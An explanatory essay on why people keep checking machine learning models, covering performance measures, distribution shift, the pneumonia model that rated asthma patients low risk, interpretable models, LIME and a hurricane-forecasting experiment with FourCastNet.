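# Why people still check the predictions and decisions of machine learning models

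## Test accuracy, deployment and the points at which people check a model

A machine learning model is a computer program whose rules are learned from examples rather than written by developers. To build one that recognises skin cancer, developers collect thousands of photographs that doctors have already diagnosed, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the diagnoses. Hospitals use such models to flag patients at risk, forecasters use them to track storms, and software companies use them to write code. Many of these models score very well on tests before anyone uses them. People still check them, partly because a test score measures only some of what a user needs to know.

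Developers call the recorded answer the label. They keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as test data, so that the score on them shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its training examples. They then deploy the model, running it on real cases where its outputs affect what somebody does. These cases usually have no label yet, which is why people need the model, but it also means that a wrong output can look exactly like a right one at first.

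A prediction is an estimate, and a decision is what a person or institution does about it. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that a prediction is only as useful as the action it leads to. QRISK3, a calculator used in British primary care, estimates an adult's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and a high score leads to preventive treatment that is known to work. An equally accurate model for predicting psychosis would prevent much less illness because few effective preventive treatments exist, though it might still help in planning care.

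Models usually turn predictions into decisions with a threshold, the score above which they raise an alert. Suppose that a missed case does *b* units of harm, a false alert does *a* units, and an alert averts the harm of a miss. For a case with probability *p*, alerting is worthwhile when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, the threshold should be 10%. Somebody has to judge that ratio, because test data cannot supply it.

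### Measures of performance

Once a model has a threshold, each prediction falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, cases it flags), false negatives (FN, cases it misses), false positives (FP, non-cases it flags) and true negatives (TN, non-cases it does not flag). Four common measures are ratios of the counts in these groups.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases, the share of outputs that are correct.
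- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true cases that the model flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its alerts that are correct.

Two more measures use the model's scores directly and need no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random true case higher than a random non-case, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk of a disease, about 20% have it.

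A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score of a calibrated model keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but it makes all the stated probabilities wrong. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, says that researchers frequently neglect calibration. It also warns against reading an AUROC on its own, since 0.85 is less impressive if an existing free risk score reaches 0.83.

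PPV surprises people most often because it depends on how common the condition is. For example, developers might test a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people, half of whom have the condition, and a clinic might then use it on 10,000 people, 2% of whom have it.

| | Test set (50% positive) | Deployment (2% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 200 |
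| True alerts | 4,500 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 20 |
| False alerts | 500 | 980 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 4,500 | 8,820 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 90% | 15.5% |

The model is equally good at telling the two groups apart in both columns. But 10% of 9,800 healthy people is 980, and that swamps 90% of 200. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

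where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. To bring PPV up to even 50% in the clinic, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to reach about 98.2%. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here, since a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

The model can still be useful with a PPV of 15.5%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, 180 correct alerts justify up to 1,620 false ones, and the model produces 980. Still, a nurse who answers the alerts will find nothing wrong more than five times in six, and she would not have known this from the test-set figures.

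### When the data change

The test set in the example was not representative. Representative data contain the kinds of cases that a model meets in deployment, in similar proportions and recorded in the same way. Test data seldom meet all these conditions, because they usually come from the same pool as the training data and have the same gaps. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a well-known classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The snow was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but fails outside them, and the classifier would have scored well on a test set in which most of the wolves also appeared in snow.

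Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. Durán describes a face recognition system that works well until people start wearing surgical masks during a pandemic. Each face still belongs to the same person, but the pictures no longer resemble the uncovered faces the developers designed the system for.

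In other cases the outcome becomes rarer or more common, while people with and without the condition look much as they did before. This happens when a model moves from a specialist hospital, where many patients have the disease, to a family practice, where few do. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay about the same, but PPV falls, as the table shows, and the model is no longer well calibrated. A model calibrated on half-positive data has even odds built into its scores, but at 2% prevalence the odds are 1 to 49. A stated probability of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to real odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of 15.5%.

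The relation between inputs and outcome can also change. Suppose a model uses age and blood test results to predict whether a patient will die from an infection. If a new drug then helps more patients survive, the model will overstate their risk, even though its inputs look normal.

How soon people notice a change depends on what has changed. Anyone who looks at strange inputs will notice them at once. If the outcome becomes rarer, the number of alerts changes; in the worked example, the share of people flagged falls from 50% to 11.6%. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can stay hidden until the outcomes are known, which can take ten years for a ten-year risk score. Real changes also tend to occur together, so they often don't fit neatly into one of these categories.

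Even with no shift, a model can be wrong about what matters because the label may differ from what the user wants to know. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs but trained it to predict future health costs. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients, in large part because they had less access to care, so the algorithm passed over many who needed help. Testing it against the same cost label would not have revealed the problem.

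### Reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability is how consistently a model gives correct outputs in the conditions where it is used. Trustworthiness is whether it deserves to be relied on for a given purpose, and trust is whether people do rely on it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever is trusted. Its example is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. People make the opposite mistake when prejudice leads them to doubt somebody competent.

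Many models are opaque, meaning that no human can follow all the calculations behind an output. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. A popular alternative is to justify belief through transparency, by showing how the model arrived at the output. For Durán, the evidence for reliability lies mostly outside the algorithm, much as confidence in a microscope rests on the laws of optics and on trained observers. He sorts this evidence into three types: technical performance, including validation against independent data; fit with scientific concepts and expert knowledge; and acceptance by wider communities after debate, testing and replication.

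His main example shows why he wants more than the technical kind. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. (Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not what an AUROC measures, but his argument doesn't depend on that reading.) The network used facial traits such as the distance between the eyes, but crime is a legal and social category, and no accepted body of knowledge connects the two. So even a high score gives no good reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal.

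A model's reliability may also depend on where it is used. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local clinicians. Durán does not settle how to weigh one kind of evidence against another, which is a gap for anyone who has to approve a model.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that trustworthy AI is the wrong goal. Trust between people presumes goodwill or reciprocity, and current AI systems are capable of neither. Trust as an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope, encourages carelessness. They also object to using "trustworthy" to mean only measurably reliable, because error counts leave out what the errors are like. If an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a model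 is right in 990, the model has the better record, but its ten mistakes may be ones that no doctor would make. In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. People lack the rough sense of a model's likely mistakes that they have of other people's.

Success rates also don't show how close a system came to failing when it succeeded, according to Pritchard (2026) in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it if a flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard's argument concerns only systems that generate content such as text.

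Durán has answered an argument similar to the strange-error one, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's claim that a single rare but egregious error can defeat the case for an algorithm's reliability. He proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, that suggests some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing; if not, it may have been bad luck. This may rescue reliabilism as a theory of justification, but it works only after somebody has noticed the error, so it leaves people with more checking to do. The case against the word "trustworthy" seems strongest where the word leads people to stop checking. It is weaker against the modest sense above, in which a model can deserve reliance for one stated purpose while people keep testing it.

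### Where people check, and the reasons they give

People check a model at four points. Before it is used, they inspect the training data, the label and, if the model is simple enough to read, its rules. This is the easiest time to discover that a model predicts cost when its users care about illness.

The model is next tested on new cases. The stricter form of this test is external validation, which uses data from a place or period not used to build the model. Si and colleagues report that models that do well on data from their own source often show poorer ranking and calibration elsewhere, yet external validation remains relatively rare. They add that no tool is ever fully validated, because populations and medical practice keep changing.

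During deployment, a reviewer can examine a single output and accept or override it. This is the only check that can stop a particular mistake from reaching the person it would affect. However, the reviewer may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it.

Monitoring over time means comparing a model's outputs with outcomes as they come in, and tracking how many alerts it raises and how often reviewers override them. It is the main defence against distribution shift after release. Abdelqader and colleagues say that most deployed clinical tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

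Machines can do much of the measuring. People who want a person to stay involved, especially in single decisions, usually begin by arguing that a person can catch errors. For example, a doctor who sees the patient may catch an error that the model made because it had only the record. They also say that a person can judge what the label leaves out, as when a doctor considers how ill a patient is and the label records only the cost of treatment.

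People also check models because they are responsible for the decisions. Abdelqader and colleagues observe that vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and hospitals point to the vendor's certificates, while the clinician who signs the order remains accountable whether she follows the model or overrides it. European rules also provide for people who can overrule high-risk systems.

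Finally, someone checking a prediction can listen to objections from the person it concerns. American physicians use software called NarxCare to estimate a patient's risk of misusing pain medication. Durán cites the case of a patient called Kathryn. The software wrongly flagged her as a drug user because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name, which she could have explained to anyone who asked.

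## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Home treatment cost far less than hospital care, and patients with mild cases were usually more comfortable at home. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death, and doctors would admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. The most accurate candidate was a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. The researchers decided not to try it on patients because a simpler model had learned from the project's data that people with asthma were less likely to die.

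*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the larger of the project's two datasets, which held the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, and the label was whether the patient died in hospital. The researchers trained eight models, each by a different method, on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and kept the other 4,352 as test data. The models included the neural network, logistic regression (a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted findings) and a program that learned if-then rules.

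Cooper and colleagues compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. For any share between 10% and 60%, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from the other models would take at least 27,000 more patients, and over two million for some pairs of models.

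*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, makes the network's lead look much bigger. It reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. Those figures match the results that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* for the project's second dataset, which covered 2,287 patients. The models predicted whether a patient would die, have a severe complication or need emergency admission to intensive care. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But a set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, so choosing the rules over the network would have lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01. Logistic regression had also reached 0.829 when the researchers trained it on half as many patients,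 so 0.774 probably reflects how they built that one model. On the larger dataset, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at about 0.02.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) tested how the team's rule learner performed when some errors counted more than others. When all errors counted equally, it reached 89.9% accuracy on the test patients by labelling nearly everybody low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a needless admission, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low risk died, or about 1%, the rate the project's clinicians were looking for.

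The researchers had a large test set and a sensible measure of success, but they found the problem only by reading the rules. On one of the datasets, the program had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would find this odd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

### Risk with treatment and risk without it

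The rule was a correct description of the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. A doctor deciding whether to send somebody home needs a different number. If *x* stands for a patient's findings, the two quantities are:

- what the records show: P(death | *x*, the care that such patients received)
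- what the decision requires: P(death | *x*, treatment at home)

For a young person with mild pneumonia, the risk of death with treatment may be almost the same as the risk without it. For asthma patients the two risks were very different, because doctors had recognised the danger and acted on it. If doctors had followed the model, they would have withheld the treatment that made its estimates low.

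The test data could not reveal this because the asthma patients in it had received intensive care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, and that the test set includes 400 who received intensive care. About 20 of them die. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk also predicts 20 deaths, so it looks well calibrated for this group. If doctors then sent 400 similar patients home, about 100 would die.

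A model that correctly predicted asthma patients' risk without hospital care would do worse on the test. It would give each asthma patient a 25% risk and predict 100 deaths where the records contain 20, so a developer choosing by test score would reject it. More records of the same kind would not help, and the original data already came from 78 hospitals. External validation at another hospital would not help either if its doctors also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The data included no asthma patients treated at home, because the database covered only hospital inpatients. The label was therefore death under hospital care, while users wanted to know the risk of death without it.

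Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but they ruled that out as unethical because some severely ill people would be treated at home. They suggested randomising the clinicians instead, so that only some would have the model's advice.

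The second dataset included people treated at home, but this solved only part of the problem. In its test set of 686 patients, the network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five (1.3%) had one of the severe outcomes. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those (1.8%) had a severe outcome. On these figures, the network would send many more people home without extra harm, and Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following it could save American health care about $1.5 billion a year. However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. Nobody knows how they would have fared at home, and the estimate assumes that their outcomes would have been the same. If the network recommended home treatment for an asthma patient whom intensive care had saved, that patient's survival would count as a success for the network.

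Cooper and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is a good reason to think such models can be useful, but the doctors in the trial could weigh the model's advice against what they saw. A doctor would probably admit an asthma patient who was struggling to breathe even if the model rated the patient as low risk.

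### Why the researchers gave up the network

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But the researchers were worried because they could not tell what else needed fixing. They had not seen the asthma pattern in the network itself, but inferred it was there because a less accurate, rule-based program had found it in the data. By the same reasoning, the network had probably picked up other patterns that the rules had missed.

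Their example was pregnancy. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending these women home. The case was hypothetical, and the larger dataset did not record pregnancy. The network could still have learned a similar pattern indirectly, as an unusually low risk among young women, which would have been harder to spot than a rule that mentioned asthma.

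The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but it gave each finding one visible weight, so someone could change the weight for asthma from negative to zero or positive.

This choice was easy to defend because little accuracy was at stake. It would be much harder to defend if the opaque model were far better, because then people would die from the readable model's errors. The case also complicates Durán's view that the evidence for a model's reliability lies mostly outside the algorithm. Medical knowledge, one of his types of evidence, exposed the fault, but the researchers could compare the model with medical knowledge only because one of their models was readable.

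### How a doctor reads and edits one term

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *p*. The function *g* turns that probability into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline for the average patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that gives the extra contribution of two findings together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training algorithm fits the curves first and then looks for pairs that would reduce the remaining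 errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Together with the 46 single findings, that makes 56 terms.

A doctor reads a prediction by adding up the terms. With an average death rate of about 10%, the baseline is roughly −2.2. The age term is about −0.25 for people under 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more. An 86-year-old whose other terms are zero therefore scores −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, which converts to a risk of about 14%. If a fever adds one point, her score rises to −0.85 and her risk to about 30%.

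The asthma term has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for everybody else, and the model had again learned that asthma lowers the risk. Suppose the term subtracts 0.3 for patients with asthma. An otherwise average patient with asthma then has a predicted risk of 7.6% instead of 10%. A doctor who distrusts the term can set it to zero, which returns the predicted risk to 10%, or to, say, +0.4, which raises it to 14.2%. The rest of the model stays the same, because each term contributes zero on average and the others don't depend on this one.

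She cannot confirm from the data that +0.4 is right, though. It is her own estimate of what would happen without intensive care, and it would count as an error on a test set from the same hospitals. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining may hide the problem rather than solve it, even though it looks more objective. Caruana and colleagues warn that when features are correlated, removing one changes the curves of the others. Here, the wheezing term might take on part of the asthma term's effect.

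On the test patients, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. So for this problem, a readable model didn't require giving up accuracy. The additive model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

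The researchers on the original project had missed both of these patterns, even though some of their models were readable. One reason may be that the rule sets Cooper and colleagues tested on this dataset contained between 90 and 427 rules each, so even someone who read them all could have overlooked an important one.

Doctors' judgements also affected the data in less obvious ways. The database recorded a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that can indicate kidney damage, when nobody had measured it or when the result was assumed to be normal. The model gave patients with a zero a lower risk, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. This pattern is useful only as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If a hospital began to test everyone, a zero would no longer suggest that a patient had looked healthy to a doctor.

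People can read a curve without knowing why it has its shape. Predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, but Caruana and colleagues say that either could come from overfitting or from correlations with something else. People can think of a plausible explanation for almost any jump, including one that occurs in the sample by chance.

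A model can also be too large for anyone to read in full. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and over 4,000 terms. The researchers looked only at the terms that contributed most to the predictions for individual patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. This is a sensible way to check a single prediction, but it will not reveal faults that affect only other patients.

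In a talk, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95 on its test set. He said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most neural networks used to interpret X-rays, because they take in pixels and have no list of findings for an expert to go through. People who want to use such a network and still check the reasons for its predictions need another method.

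### Explaining one prediction with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), a method for explaining individual predictions. It works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier, without access to its internals. Even if a model is too complicated to describe as a whole, a simple formula may approximate it well enough for cases similar to the one being explained.

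1. It represents the text as a list of the words in it, each of which can be present (1) or absent (0).
2. It makes many altered copies of the text, each with some of the words removed at random.
3. It runs the original classifier on every copy and records the predicted probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original text count for more.
5. It fits a simple weighted sum that reproduces the recorded probabilities as closely as possible while using only a few words.

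The words in that sum and their weights are the explanation. If removing a word usually lowers the predicted probability, the word gets a large positive weight. For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys them out instead of removing words.

Formally, LIME looks for the explanation *g*, among a family *G* of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

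Here *f* is the original classifier, *z* is an altered copy, and *z*′ is the same copy written as zeros and ones. L adds up the weighted squared differences between the outputs of the classifier and its simple stand-in over all the copies. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original case *x* grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any explanation that used more than *K* words or patches, to limit how much a person has to read.

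LIME's developers trained a classifier on posts from online discussion groups to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This shortcut worked on the held-out messages because they had the same headers.

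People don't need expertise in machine learning to spot this kind of problem. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts who saw LIME's explanations could pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. They could also improve a poor classifier by telling the researchers which words it should ignore.

The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to be flawed, then asked people whether they trusted it before and after showing them explanations that highlighted the snow in the background. They concluded that explanations helped people know when not to trust the network, and why.

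LIME would probably have caught the asthma problem too, if somebody had used it to explain a prediction for a patient with asthma. Its short list of factors would have shown asthma as a reason for low risk, and a doctor would have objected. An explanation for a patient without asthma might not have revealed the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a way to choose a varied set of cases for people to inspect, but that set can still leave out a rare group.

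The method also has technical limits. If the classifier's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. An explanation made of patches also can't show a reason that depends on the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" because of their overall colour.

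### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Once an explanation points to snow or message headers, almost anyone can see that they shouldn't matter. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for.

The researchers planted shortcuts in the training images so that they knew what was wrong with each model. In a dataset of hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of every child in the pre-puberty group. In other versions they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

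Before testing any explanations, they checked that each model had learned to rely on the shortcut. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the model had not put in the class associated with it, added the shortcut, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A model counted as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

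They then tried three types of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that most affected a prediction. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Feature attribution and concept activation could detect the shortcut when it was visible and the user knew to look for it, but they did less well with the blurred background. To imitate a user who did not know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues gave faulty and normal models the same ordinary images, without any tag or stripes, and compared the explanations. This is much like explaining the pneumonia network's predictions only for patients without asthma. If the two sets of explanations look alike, somebody inspecting the faulty model cannot tell from them that anything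 is wrong. None of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut in this test.

Feature attribution also sometimes highlighted a tag that the model ignored. A person who trusted the highlighting might discard a sound model.

These measurements don't show how people would interpret the explanations, so the researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model themselves. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw explanations, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned participants identify the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

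These results don't directly contradict the wolf experiment. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME, and all their tasks used images, where an explanation is a pattern of highlighted pixels rather than a short list of words. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes scoring any type of explanation by how well it detects unknown shortcuts, and argues in its title that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, a person still has to notice it and recognise it as a fault. The study with 200 participants is more relevant to that point, and it suggests that showing people explanations is a weak safeguard against faults they haven't thought of.

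People who suspect a particular fault can often test for it without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues checked their own models by adding the shortcut and seeing whether the prediction changed, which also works on a model that nobody can interpret. The Pittsburgh researchers could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in patients' records and watched how the network's risk estimates changed. With only 46 findings, they could have done this for all of them and asked a doctor about each result. That might well have turned up chronic lung disease and chest pain too, although it would have missed patterns that depend on several findings at once.

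There is no such list for an X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues mention an earlier network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used. To test for that, someone would have to wonder whether the scanner mattered and have images of similar patients from more than one type.

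## Hurricane forecasts by models that have seen few strong storms

The Pittsburgh researchers could not measure how much their missing cases mattered, because that would have meant treating severely ill people at home. Weather researchers can measure the effect of missing cases by taking strong storms out of a model's training data, training it again, and seeing how badly it then forecasts strong storms.

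A conventional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A machine learning model instead learns from past weather, usually from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of decades of global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, an early model of this kind that anyone can train, takes 20 variables, such as pressure and wind, at every point on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. The training labels are the reanalysis values for that later time. To forecast five days ahead, the model runs 20 times, with each output becoming the next input.

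Strong storms make up very little of the data these models train on. Only five to seven a year worldwide reach Category 5, the top of the wind scale for hurricanes, and each covers a small area. FourCastNet's grid has about a million points, and only about 160 of them lie within 200 km of a hurricane's centre. Training roughly minimizes the average error over the globe, which can be low even when a model gets those points badly wrong. A hurricane's track is easier to learn than its intensity because the large-scale winds that steer it are common.

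### Removing the strong storms

Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Researchers can't score a forecast of such a storm because they have no observations to compare it with. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore made real storms unfamiliar to FourCastNet by removing similar ones from its training data.

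The researchers trained one version of the model on the full reanalysis for 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. This removed a quarter of the snapshots and roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. To test whether having less data could by itself make the forecasts worse, they trained a third version with the same number of snapshots removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

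The models were tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. That is roughly Category 5 in the reanalysis, which blurs storms and makes them look weaker than they were. By comparison, Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025, had a measured minimum of 892 hPa, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

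Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full version and the randomly thinned version showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day later than it did. Every forecast from the version without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. The version without strong storms kept up for about a day, but its storms almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa, the limit of its training data, and barely got below 980. When the researchers started it from a storm already past that limit, it predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the lowest pressure that occurred. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was breaking down. The full version also tended to underestimate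 the storms' strength, but by much less.

These errors are dangerous because they are all underestimates of a storm's strength. An emergency manager would have read a forecast of a Category 3 hurricane, with no warning that the forecast was unreliable, while a Category 5 hurricane approached.

The usual tests would not have exposed the problem. The version trained without strong storms scored about as well as the other two on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. It even predicted the tracks of the 20 test storms about as well as the full version did. Representative test data would not have been enough either, because strong storms would be a small share of it, as they are in reality, and an average over all the weather would hide the failures. To find them, someone has to decide to score the strong storms separately.

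Nor would it have helped to check the forecasts against physics. Above the layer of air near the surface, the winds in a real hurricane approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, where *g* is gravity, *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure and *r* is the distance from the centre. The right side combines the effects of the wind *V* curving around the centre and the Earth's rotation, *f*. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the full version and the version trained without strong storms broke this balance, and the full version came no closer to it. A meteorologist using this check would have found fault with both and could not have told which one could forecast a Category 5 storm.

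### Which gaps in the data matter

Two versions of the model were each trained with a quarter of the data left out. The version trained without strong storms forecast them very badly, even though leaving out the same share of ordinary weather did almost no harm.

The version trained without strong tropical storms had still learned from many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often go that low. Those storms did not help because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air. A hurricane gets its energy from condensing moisture, so its pressure and wind are related differently.

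Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These versions did much better in the missing basin than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. They predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the full version. FourCastNet had evidently learned something about strong hurricanes in one ocean that carried over to another.

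Leaving out examples from one region therefore harmed the forecasts less than leaving out a kind of event. It still harmed them somewhat, perhaps because these versions of the model had fewer strong storms to learn from. This also makes it harder to tell when a model is forecasting something unlike its training data. A storm that breaks every record in the Atlantic may resemble several Pacific storms in that data, and the data may contain no tropical examples of a pressure that is common worldwide.

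The experiment covered one model and one type of weather. The researchers chose FourCastNet partly because training it takes relatively little computing power, but each of the 25 versions they trained still took about a week on four graphics processors. They expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they have not shown this. A storm can also be rare because of its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another machine learning model, predicted storm tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

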